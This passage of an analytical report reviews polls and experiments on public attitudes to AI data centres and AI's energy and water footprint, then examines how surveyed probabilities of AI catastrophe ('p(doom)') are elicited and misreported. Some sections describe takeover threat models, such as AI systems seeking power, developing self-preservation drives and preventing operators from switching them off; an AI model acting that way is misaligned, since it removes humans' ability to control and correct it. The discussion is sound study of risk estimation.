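Concern about nearby residents' quality of life increased most, though none of the well-known figures measures effects such as noise, traffic or the look of a large building. If figures for the energy and water used by single queries were the main cause of the change, concern about the environment would probably have risen most.

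Polls differ widely on how many people oppose a data centre in their area. In November 2025, 40% of respondents supported one and 32% opposed one (Axios, *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*, 2026). By May 2026, a Gallup poll had found seven in ten opposed, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). Gallup asked about an "AI data center", so some of the difference may come from the wording.

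Surveys that repeat their own questions are better evidence of a trend. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition to local data centers grew from 49% to 61% in four months, while views of AI in general held steady. The increase therefore isn't explained by a worsening opinion of AI.

It may still explain part of the underlying hostility. In a randomised experiment described in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), researchers at the University of Virginia compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. They concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judge a proposed data centre by their view of the AI industry. The institute's overview gives no effect sizes. Attitudes to AI could set the general level of opposition, while local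 news about construction and bills raises it.

Many people hold these views without feeling well informed. Most Americans said they don't know a lot about data centres, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026). Those who have heard more are more negative. In Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026), 67% of people who had heard a lot thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, against 42% of those who had heard a little. News coverage may have turned people who had heard a lot against data centres, but people who already disliked a nearby project would also read more about it.

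The belief that data centres raise electricity bills shows how hard it is to check opinions against facts. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that data centres slightly lowered average American electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Extra demand can do this by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. But the estimate is a national average and stops before the construction boom of 2025 and 2026, so people who blame a data centre for a higher bill this year could still be right.

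### Have the figures entered local disputes?

Worries about water and electricity have clearly contributed to opposition to data centres. Opponents in the Gallup poll named water use (18%), energy use (18%) and higher utility bills (15%) among their reasons, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) cites a poll by the news site Heatmap in which water and electricity use were the most persuasive arguments against data centres. It also describes opposition from residents of Tucson, Arizona, to a project because of its water consumption.

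None of this shows that residents or legislators relied on the bottle of water or the ten Google searches. The documented disputes over numbers concern whole facilities, as in Cerrillos in Chile and Newton County in Georgia, and Ren's testimony to Vermont legislators was about local supply and peak demand. A frightening figure about emails may have made some residents more suspicious before a project arrived, but nobody has measured that. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) notes that research on public opinion about data centres is still limited.

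Advocates of data centres also use polls to make their case. In Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), pollsters told 1,008 registered voters that modern data centres recycle water like car washes and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. Afterwards, 33% said they were more supportive and 13% said they were less supportive. The Rainey Center concluded that opposition is based on a misconception about water and "collapses when voters hear the truth".

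The result doesn't support that conclusion. More than half of the voters didn't report becoming more or less supportive, and the centre describes no control group that didn't read the message. People who have just read a favourable statement can easily guess what the pollster hopes to hear. The statement was also selective, because it left out that water that evaporates in a cooling tower can't be recirculated and that power plants use water too. Verasight's question has the same flaw in the opposite direction, because both pollsters presented a contested claim as background and then measured the response.

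### Can a message change beliefs?

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to five groups. Four groups read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist that presented AI's environmental impact as either good or bad, and the fifth group read nothing.

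Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from -100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive texts raised the average by 20.5 points and the negative texts lowered it by 29.4, so a few sentences were enough to change the average rating from positive to negative. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

The effects on policy and behaviour were weaker:

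| Outcome, on scales up to 100 | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for regulating AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

The positive and negative texts differed in subject as well as tone. The positive ones were about saving energy in buildings, which overlaps with the question about subsidies, while the negative ones were about AI in general. That may explain why only the positive texts had a large effect on answers about subsidies. The fall in intended use comes from answers participants gave minutes after reading the text, and Brodeur and colleagues did not check whether anyone went on to use AI less.

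All the texts also made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by 3.7 to 5.3 points out of 100. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants had not yet reconciled AI's energy use with its potential to save energy. If so, even a one-sided text can make people notice gaps in their knowledge.

The experiment varied the tone of the message and who delivered it, but not the size of any figure. To test the effect of the numbers, researchers could tell one group that a query uses 3 Wh and another that it uses 0.3 Wh, then ask both the same questions. If their answers barely differed, correcting the "ten times" claim would improve the record but have little effect on opinion.

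Interviews suggest that people remember the impression a number left but not the number itself. In *Relief or displacement?* (2025), an elementary school teacher said she had used AI more until she "saw some stuff about how much water is used", but she gave no amount. A science teacher in the same study had told colleagues about the water that cools the servers.

When people do remember a comparison, it can be badly wrong. ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI's environmental costs* (2026) reports that focus group participants in Australia recalled hearing that one prompt is enough to kill a tree, or that generating a sentence is like pouring five litres of water down the drain. Five litres is almost ten times the Washington Post's figure for a whole email, and about 5,000 times the figure for Google's median prompt once power plants' water is included. The researchers recommend making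 AI's impacts more vivid and relatable, but their own examples show the risk, because these comparisons were memorable and conveyed nothing accurate about the amount.

Masley describes something similar in the podcast *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026). People at parties told him using ChatGPT was terrible for the environment, and when he asked why, they said it used ten times as much energy as a Google search. He argues that they had never considered how little energy a search uses. With water, he thinks people compare the bottle with what they drink in a day, which is tiny compared with the water used to produce their food, clothes and electricity. These are one critic's recollections, but they offer a plausible reason why a correct figure might not reassure people who have nothing to compare it with.

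### Do beliefs change what people do?

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) tested an energy label for AI models on 365 British adults. Participants chose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. The control group saw only the stars. The others also saw a label, like the one on European appliances, that gave the stronger model an F for energy efficiency and the weaker one a B.

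The share of people who chose the weaker, more efficient model was 4.7% without the label and 39.3% with it. The paper reports an odds ratio of 12.89 (95% confidence interval 6.11 to 27.17). This is larger than the ratio of the two shares, which is about eight, because odds divide the number of people who chose the model by the number who didn't. The paper also reports a chi-square statistic of 269.63, although its own counts give about 65. With either value, the effect is far too large to be chance. The label worked better on people with stronger environmental attitudes.

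Both models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but people who had seen the label and picked the "efficient" one were less satisfied with it (a median score of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expect worse answers perceive worse answers. That is likely, but participants chose their own groups, and those who care about energy may also be harder to please. Assigning the models at random would separate the two explanations.

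Klesel and Messer also looked for moral licensing, in which people who have done something virtuous feel free to be less careful afterwards. Those who chose the efficient model did not send significantly more or longer prompts. The study had very little chance of detecting such an effect, however, with a statistical power of 5% for the number of prompts and 12% for their length. (Researchers usually aim for 80%.)

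The label changed behaviour without giving any figure, which suggests that people don't need to understand watt-hours to act on energy information. But the choice had almost no consequences for participants, who had one low-stakes task, earned £1 and would never use either model again.

People are less willing to choose the greener option when it makes them wait. In *When LLMs Slow Down*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 89 American computer science students a working chatbot with five "eco modes", each slower than the last, and showed them the estimated carbon savings. Students chose the mildest mode in about 45% of interactions and the slowest in fewer than 5%. Those with stronger environmental views were more willing at first, but they too gave up when the delays became disruptive.

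Smaller studies of feedback tools also find that awareness rises more easily than use falls:

- Nine students tried a tool that showed them ChatGPT's footprint for a week. They rated how much they had learned at 4.11 out of 5, but many found it hard to cut back on something so useful (*GPTFootprint* (2025)).
- Sixteen children aged 6 to 12 who saw an estimate for every prompt set limits on their use and debated which questions were worth asking, as Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?*. The sessions did not test whether the limits lasted.
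- Messages about the environment increased users' trust in an image generator but tended not to change their intentions, according to Oregon State University's *Design tweaks promote responsible AI use*. Making users search for existing images and describe what they wanted did change them.

Patkar and colleagues report a more encouraging result from a five-day trial with 11 people, who could switch their chatbot between three modes. Participants used the most efficient mode for 55.8% of prompts, which the researchers estimate cut energy use by 47%. They assume that without the switch, participants would have sent every prompt to the most powerful model. The trial had no control group, so nobody can tell how many would have used a smaller model anyway. The most powerful mode handled fewer than a quarter of the prompts but accounted for about 89% of the estimated energy.

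Some of these tools and papers contain the kind of figures whose effects they study. Kim and colleagues' interface measures savings against a server that handles one request at a time. Most of the saving comes from batching, which commercial services already do, so the interface overstates what a user of a popular chatbot could save by waiting. It also multiplies the result by 1,217 queries a year, because the saving on one query is "very small". Dangol and colleagues estimate that their two sessions with 16 children emitted 1 to 2 kg of carbon dioxide. At Google's location-based figure of 0.09 g per prompt, that would take 11,000 to 22,000 prompts, so they must have used a far higher figure per prompt.

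Klesel and Messer write in their introduction that a medium-length GPT-3 response requires half a litre of water. The paper they cite, *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, gives that amount for 10 to 50 responses. Patkar and colleagues repeat the comparison of the emissions from training one model with the lifetime emissions of several cars. Neither claim affects the experiments, but both show that specialists also accept the headline numbers.

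### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Communicators fear that readers will trust a figure less if its source admits uncertainty. But they also fear that readers who later discover that the source hid its doubts will trust it much less.

The main evidence on the first fear comes from five experiments with 5,780 participants, which Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues published in PNAS in 2020. One was a preregistered replication with a national sample, and another ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as global warming and immigration. Some saw only a plain figure, while others were also told how uncertain it was, either as a numerical range or in words. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. A writer who gives "0.3 Wh, with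 a plausible range of 0.1 to 4" should therefore lose less trust than one who writes that the true figure could be higher or lower.

Readers also tend to misjudge the probabilities that words are meant to convey. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives fixed meanings to terms such as "very likely", which stands for a probability of at least 90%. In a 2009 study of American readers and a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages, David Budescu and colleagues found that people took such terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought their answers closer to the official meaning. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because people who misjudge a probability near 100% have little room to err upwards, but that doesn't explain why adding the numbers helped.

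The effect of uncertainty on readers also depends on its kind. In a 2020 review of experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that ranges and margins of error tended to have neutral or positive effects on audiences, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. News about AI's footprint often presents uncertainty as a quarrel, as when Ren accused Google of hiding critical information. Explaining that the two sides were counting different water would give readers the same facts with less reason to distrust everyone involved.

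Fewer experiments have tested the second fear. In a study by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues, published in BMJ Open in 2022, British adults read either a certain-sounding or an uncertain-sounding announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, then information that conflicted with it. The conflicting information did more damage after the certain-sounding announcement. This supports the view that false confidence can backfire, though the evidence is from one study of government communication during a pandemic.

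Taken together, the experiments support stating the range, because the drawback is small and the benefit could be large. But a caveat makes the headline less striking immediately, whereas omitting it hurts the writer only if readers learn of the error. Many probably never do, and nobody has measured whether readers trust the outlets that repeated the bottle claim any less. A publisher that cared only about its own credibility might reasonably leave the caveat out, so the stronger argument for including it is that readers benefit from an accurate figure.

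We also don't know how far these results apply to AI's footprint. The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues used official statistics and scientific measurements, whose ranges are usually narrow. Epoch AI's range for one query runs from about 0.1 to as much as 4 Wh, a factor of 40, and readers may well conclude from such a wide range that nobody knows anything. Many AI figures also come from a company or a campaigner with an obvious interest in the answer. Readers could see a caveat from such a source as honesty or as an excuse, and we can't tell which from the experiments described here. The experiments also didn't follow a figure after the first reader passed it on, which is when most of AI's headline numbers lost their conditions.

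## Where do probabilities of AI catastrophe come from, and why do they differ?

Probabilities of AI catastrophe come from asking people for their judgement, because nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause human extinction the way a company can meter the electricity behind a chatbot. Published estimates range from below 1% to 99%. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, and some comes from elicitation, the procedure for asking people for an estimate. In one case, changing the form of the question lowered the public's median answer by a factor of about 750,000.

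People in the field call an estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". The term doesn't specify what counts as doom or by when it would have to happen.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known figure spread in 2023, when Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, warned in a popular talk that "50 percent of AI researchers believe there's a 10 percent or greater chance" of human extinction from our inability to control AI. BroBible's headline, "Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct," left out the 10%.

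Harris's source was AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), run by a research group in Berkeley, California. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses. It gave each person a random selection of questions, and two of these concerned extinction:

- 149 people estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%.
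- 162 other people estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%.

Half of the second group, 81 of 162, answered 10% or more, according to Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. Harris was therefore close to this group's answers, but he left out disempowerment, which could mean that people survive without control over their future. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in Time that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction. He left out both disempowerment and the inability to control AI, and so applied the 10% figure to the broader question, where the median was 5%.

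### Did only 4% respond?

Sundin objects that 162 answers from 4,271 people make a response rate of 4%. Grace, who leads the surveys, answers objections of this kind in *FAQ* (2025) by pointing out that questions were randomly assigned. People who never saw a question did not refuse to answer it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the response rate in 2022 was 17% and that more than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it.

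The reply is right about the 4%. The 162 were randomly assigned, so they are a fair sample of the people taking the survey at that point, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points around the 50%. But they may not be representative of AI researchers, because 83% of those invited never responded.

In addition, 27% of those who started the 2022 survey did not finish it, and the extinction questions came near the end. If all of them would have given a probability below 10%, the share giving 10% or more would fall from 50% to about 36%. That assumption is extreme. Grace has replied that hardly anyone dropped out, but that reply concerns the 2023 survey, which 95% finished.

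Some versions of the claim also overstated the sample size. Yuval Noah Harari and his co-authors referred in the New York Times to "over 700 top academics", but only 311 people answered either extinction question.

Sundin shows how easy it is to write the opposite headline. Respondents to a general question about advanced AI's long-run effect divided 100% among five outcomes, giving an average of 24% to "extremely good" and 26% to "on balance good". Sundin adds these to make a mock headline about a 50% chance of paradise. Of the 559 people who answered, 20% gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely good outcome, and 9% gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely bad one. Either figure alone would misrepresent the group, because many people gave substantial probabilities to both outcomes.

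### The 2023 survey and its critics

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues. It offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those contacted. Nearly all of them answered one of three extinction questions:

| Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
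| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Logically, the second row should not exceed the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. The same reversal appeared in 2022, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested it might be due to chance. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few different answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. But the gap between the means in 2023 is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, which made it seem more likely. Psychologists have found this error in many other settings.

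Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because many questions were written from the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer". He noted that some questions asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

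Dietterich's point about assuming very capable AI applies to the general question about good and bad outcomes, but not to the three questions in the table. The assumption doesn't seem to have raised the answers. In 2023, respondents to the general question gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9%, well below the 14.4 to 19.4% in the table. The general question makes that assumption and also covers other disasters besides extinction, so its figure should, if anything, be higher.

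The format of the questions is a more likely explanation. In the general question, respondents had to divide 100% between extinction and four other outcomes, while the direct questions mentioned no other outcomes. Van Erven and Dietterich are therefore right that the framing matters, though the general question also produced a 5% median.

Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funders, several of which promote effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies that much of the money was used to pay respondents, to reduce bias. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. Worried activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the median, but smaller biases are still possible. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were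 only 69% as likely as others to respond, although seniority made little difference to the answers.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents performed "a careful risk analysis", a broader objection that is harder to answer. The median time to complete the whole survey was about 16 minutes. Grace accepts that the answers are rough guesses, but argues that the survey disproved the common claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. The data support that conclusion far better than they support 5% as an estimate of the risk.

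News reports lost some of these distinctions. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gave 5% as the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", although the median for losing control was 10%. In the survey, 58% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Semafor reported this as nearly 58% having "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences", but that figure leaves out someone who answered 2%, who also thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. A share of people and a probability are easy to confuse because both are percentages.

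AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". The most quoted figures therefore date from before several years of rapid progress in AI. The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, even though between 2022 and 2023 researchers moved their forecast for AI that outperforms people at every task 13 years earlier. The stable median may reflect stable opinion, or respondents may find 5% a convenient way to say "unlikely, but possible".

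### One word for different events

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", which drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) then gathered several prominent estimates:

| Person | Probability | Event | Deadline in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
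| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "The risk" | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

Amodei's figure is the highest, but it covers outcomes that most people would survive. Hubinger's 10% is the lowest, but it may be the most alarming because it applies to only ten years, which averages about 1% a year. Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that his 10–20% applied to the next 30 years, which averages 0.4 to 0.7% a year.

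AI Impacts' questions are similarly ambiguous because they combine extinction with severe disempowerment. Grace writes that nobody knows how much of the 5% respondents assigned to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. She acknowledges that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead.

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the survey question left the median estimate at 5% and lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%. Respondents may have expected nearly all the danger within a century, but they may also have paid little attention to the date.

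Attaching a condition to an estimate can change the figure much more. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", meaning better methods for making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Suppose someone puts the chance that companies will build such a system at 30%, and the chance of losing control if they do at 80%. The overall risk by this route is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. A reporter could truthfully quote either figure, but only the 24% is a forecast of what will happen.

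Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard in 2026, the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' first question before the talks began. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend an event about extinction are likely to be worried already. But the audience explains only part of the gap, because the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in.

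The same set of answers can yield very different summaries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that researchers gave a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years, while most news reports used the median of 5%. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 17%. The mean is the right basis for calculating total energy use from energy per query, but people's beliefs about risk don't add up to a total, so neither the mean nor the median is the correct summary of them.

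### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The largest known effect of wording comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and test forecasts. Ezra Karger and colleagues describe it in the institute's 2023 report *Forecasting Existential Risks*. They asked American college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Asked for a percentage, people gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. Asked to complete "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, people gave a median of 1 in 15 million:

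15,000,000 ÷ 20 = 750,000

The versions differed in both the answer format and the examples, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from each. A blank followed by a percentage sign encourages whole numbers between 0 and 100, and someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may write 1 or 5 without considering 0.001. The examples encourage lower estimates. One was the chance of being killed by lightning, which the survey put at 1 in 300,000. The median answer put extinction from AI at 50 times less likely than that. People may have decided only that extinction was "much less likely than lightning" and then chosen a larger denominator.

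Most people probably had no figure in mind before they were asked and built one from whatever was in the question, so neither answer should be treated as the public's real belief. A poll result such as "the public sees a 5% chance of extinction" mainly reflects the poll's format.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to AI experts. Grace argues that someone who means 0.0001% and wants to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave figures well above 10%, which can't all be failed attempts to express tiny risks. Grace knows of only one study that has found such an extreme effect. These are good reasons to doubt that the researchers' 5% estimate reflects a belief that the risk is one in a million.

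But wording does affect AI researchers' answers. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. Nobody appears to have asked AI researchers the "1 in X" version of the extinction question, which would be an easy way to find out whether that wording changes their estimates.

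The institute has also corrected its description of a forecast. In 2025 it asked a panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI's progress at the end of 2030. The average prediction for the fastest scenario was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario occurring. But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario gives the same answer as one who thinks 23% is only the best guess. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its wording to match the question.

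### Experts and superforecasters

The institute's 2022 tournament tested whether debate would bring people's estimates closer together. It recruited experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and general extinction risk, along with superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Over several months, participants made individual forecasts, discussed them within their own group, and then worked in teams that mixed experts and superforecasters. The institute paid for persuasive explanations and for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers, because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to reward anyone.

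| Group | Median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| General extinction-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

After the debate, the AI experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The size of the gap is uncertain because the sample of experts was small and the two intervals overlap slightly. The superforecasters' figure, about 1 in 260, lies between the public's two answers.

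The definition also made a large difference. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts, four to six times what the same people gave for extinction in the same tournament.

Neither superforecasters nor AI experts are an obvious authority on extinction risk. Superforecasters earned their records on questions about the next few months or years, often in politics and economics, with many comparable past cases. Human extinction caused by a new technology has no precedent. AI experts know the technology better, but people who already fear extinction are more likely to enter the field, which may partly explain the experts' higher estimates.

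In a follow-up project, the institute paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Most participants came to understand the other side's arguments without adopting them. The two groups agreed more about the very long run. Much of their dispute was about how quickly AI would change the world and how well society would respond, which rewording the question can't resolve.

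### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or work experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics, to find the beliefs behind estimates of catastrophic risk. Their opinions formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs", and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge.

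These views would lead to different probabilities even if everyone agreed about the speed of progress. An operator could block most routes to extinction at the last step by switching the system off, unless the system could foresee the attempt and prevent it.

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research worried less. In his sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term means that AI systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

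Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for that is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on AI safety, where people are knowledgeable and concerned. When Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, their views barely changed.

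He also measured agreement with statements, so his results can explain why someone worries but not why that person answers 5% instead of 20%. The abstract overstates respondents' ignorance by saying that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well.

### What can the probability of a single event mean?

A 10% chance of rain can be read as a frequency: it rains on about one in ten days with that forecast. Human extinction can happen only once, so it has no frequency. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that no "objective" probability of AI doom is available, but argues that experts' subjective estimates are still useful.

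The usual alternative, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Someone who puts extinction at 10% should consider it as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. This comparison gives the number a meaning even though nobody could collect on a bet on extinction. It can also help people catch careless answers. Someone who wrote 5% can ask whether extinction really seems as likely as drawing one marked ball from 20, and someone who wrote 1 in 15 million can imagine a bag of 15 million.

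On this view, one person can put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and another at 50% without either getting a fact wrong, because the number describes what a person believes given the evidence, as well as the event itself.

The same number can also represent different states of knowledge. One person may have studied each route to catastrophe and concluded that the total risk is 10%. Another may think there is an 80% chance that the whole argument is wrong, and a 20% chance that it is right, in which case extinction is as likely as not:

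0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

New evidence about whether the argument is sound would change the second person's figure far more than the first's. Axios notes that inside AI companies a 10% p(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", while the public hears it as a safety engineer's warning about an aircraft. An engineer can base such a warning on tests, failed parts and past crashes, but a p(doom) has no comparable record, which makes it less reliable, though not necessarily too high.

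Some people doubt that survey answers reflect what respondents believe. The forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* observes that machine-learning researchers' public behaviour seems "wildly out of step" with half of them seeing a 10% chance of catastrophe. A commenter questions whether respondents thought carefully about their numbers. Behaviour is an imperfect test of belief, since people smoke and drive without seat belts despite knowing the risks. But an answer given once in a short survey is weaker evidence of belief than a figure someone has defended for years.

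### How to judge a forecast before the event

Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much in judging the forecasts. Human survival to 2100 is 99.6% likely under the superforecasters' median and 90% likely under a 10% forecast of extinction, so survival would favour the superforecasters only slightly. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so anyone who wants to judge them has to use other evidence.

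The simplest check on a set of probabilities is whether they are consistent. If they aren't, at least one must be wrong, though consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong. A specific event can't be more likely than a general one that includes it, and a risk over ten years can't exceed the same risk over a hundred. The AI Impacts respondents broke the first rule as a group, but no individual did, because each person saw only one version of the question.

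A forecaster can also show how the figure was built. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, with six steps that would all have to happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable AI agents that can plan becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
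| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% | 14% |
| This leaves humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Like Epoch AI's calculation of the energy in a ChatGPT query, this method lets a critic object to one step instead of the whole. For example, raising the two 40% figures to 60% increases the result to about 12%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%. But most of his inputs are judgements, whereas Epoch AI's were facts that a company could disclose. The method also counts only one route to disaster, and splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result if the author is reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%.

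How a forecaster revises an estimate can also help others judge it. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, putting his p(doom) above 80% in 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds of catastrophe from 1:4 to 4:1, a 16-fold increase. For that increase to be justified, what he learned in those two years should have been 16 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Forecasters who say in advance which events would change their estimates, and by how much, give others a way to check such revisions.

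Finally, people can earn credibility on questions that do get answered. The 2022 tournament included some, and the institute has since scored them. Participants underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. This error is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI, and their low figure for extinction may depend partly on expecting slow progress. But it is little evidence about whether fast progress would be fatal. Across all the questions answered by then, the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk.

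## How should an uncertain estimate of AI catastrophe be reported?

Writers who report a probability of AI catastrophe should name the outcome, the deadline and the people who gave the estimate in the same sentence as the figure, because many readers will see only that sentence. Estimates of catastrophe lose their conditions in much the same ways as energy and water figures have. They are harder to check, though, because nobody has records that could settle a dispute about extinction the way a company's records can settle one about energy. Some researchers conclude that governments should not use these probabilities at all.

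### How far does the comparison with footprints hold?

Four faults of the footprint figures recur in estimates of catastrophe:

| Fault | Footprint example | Catastrophe example |
|---|---|---|
| No stated boundary | "Five drops" of water per prompt | A p(doom) that may or may not include survival without control |
| Old inputs | Google's 2009 figure for a search | Researchers' answers from October 2023 |
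| One figure in place of a range | 0.3 Wh, from a range of about 0.1 to 4 Wh | 5%, the median of answers whose mean was 16% |
| A vivid comparison | Five cars per model | A plane that might crash |

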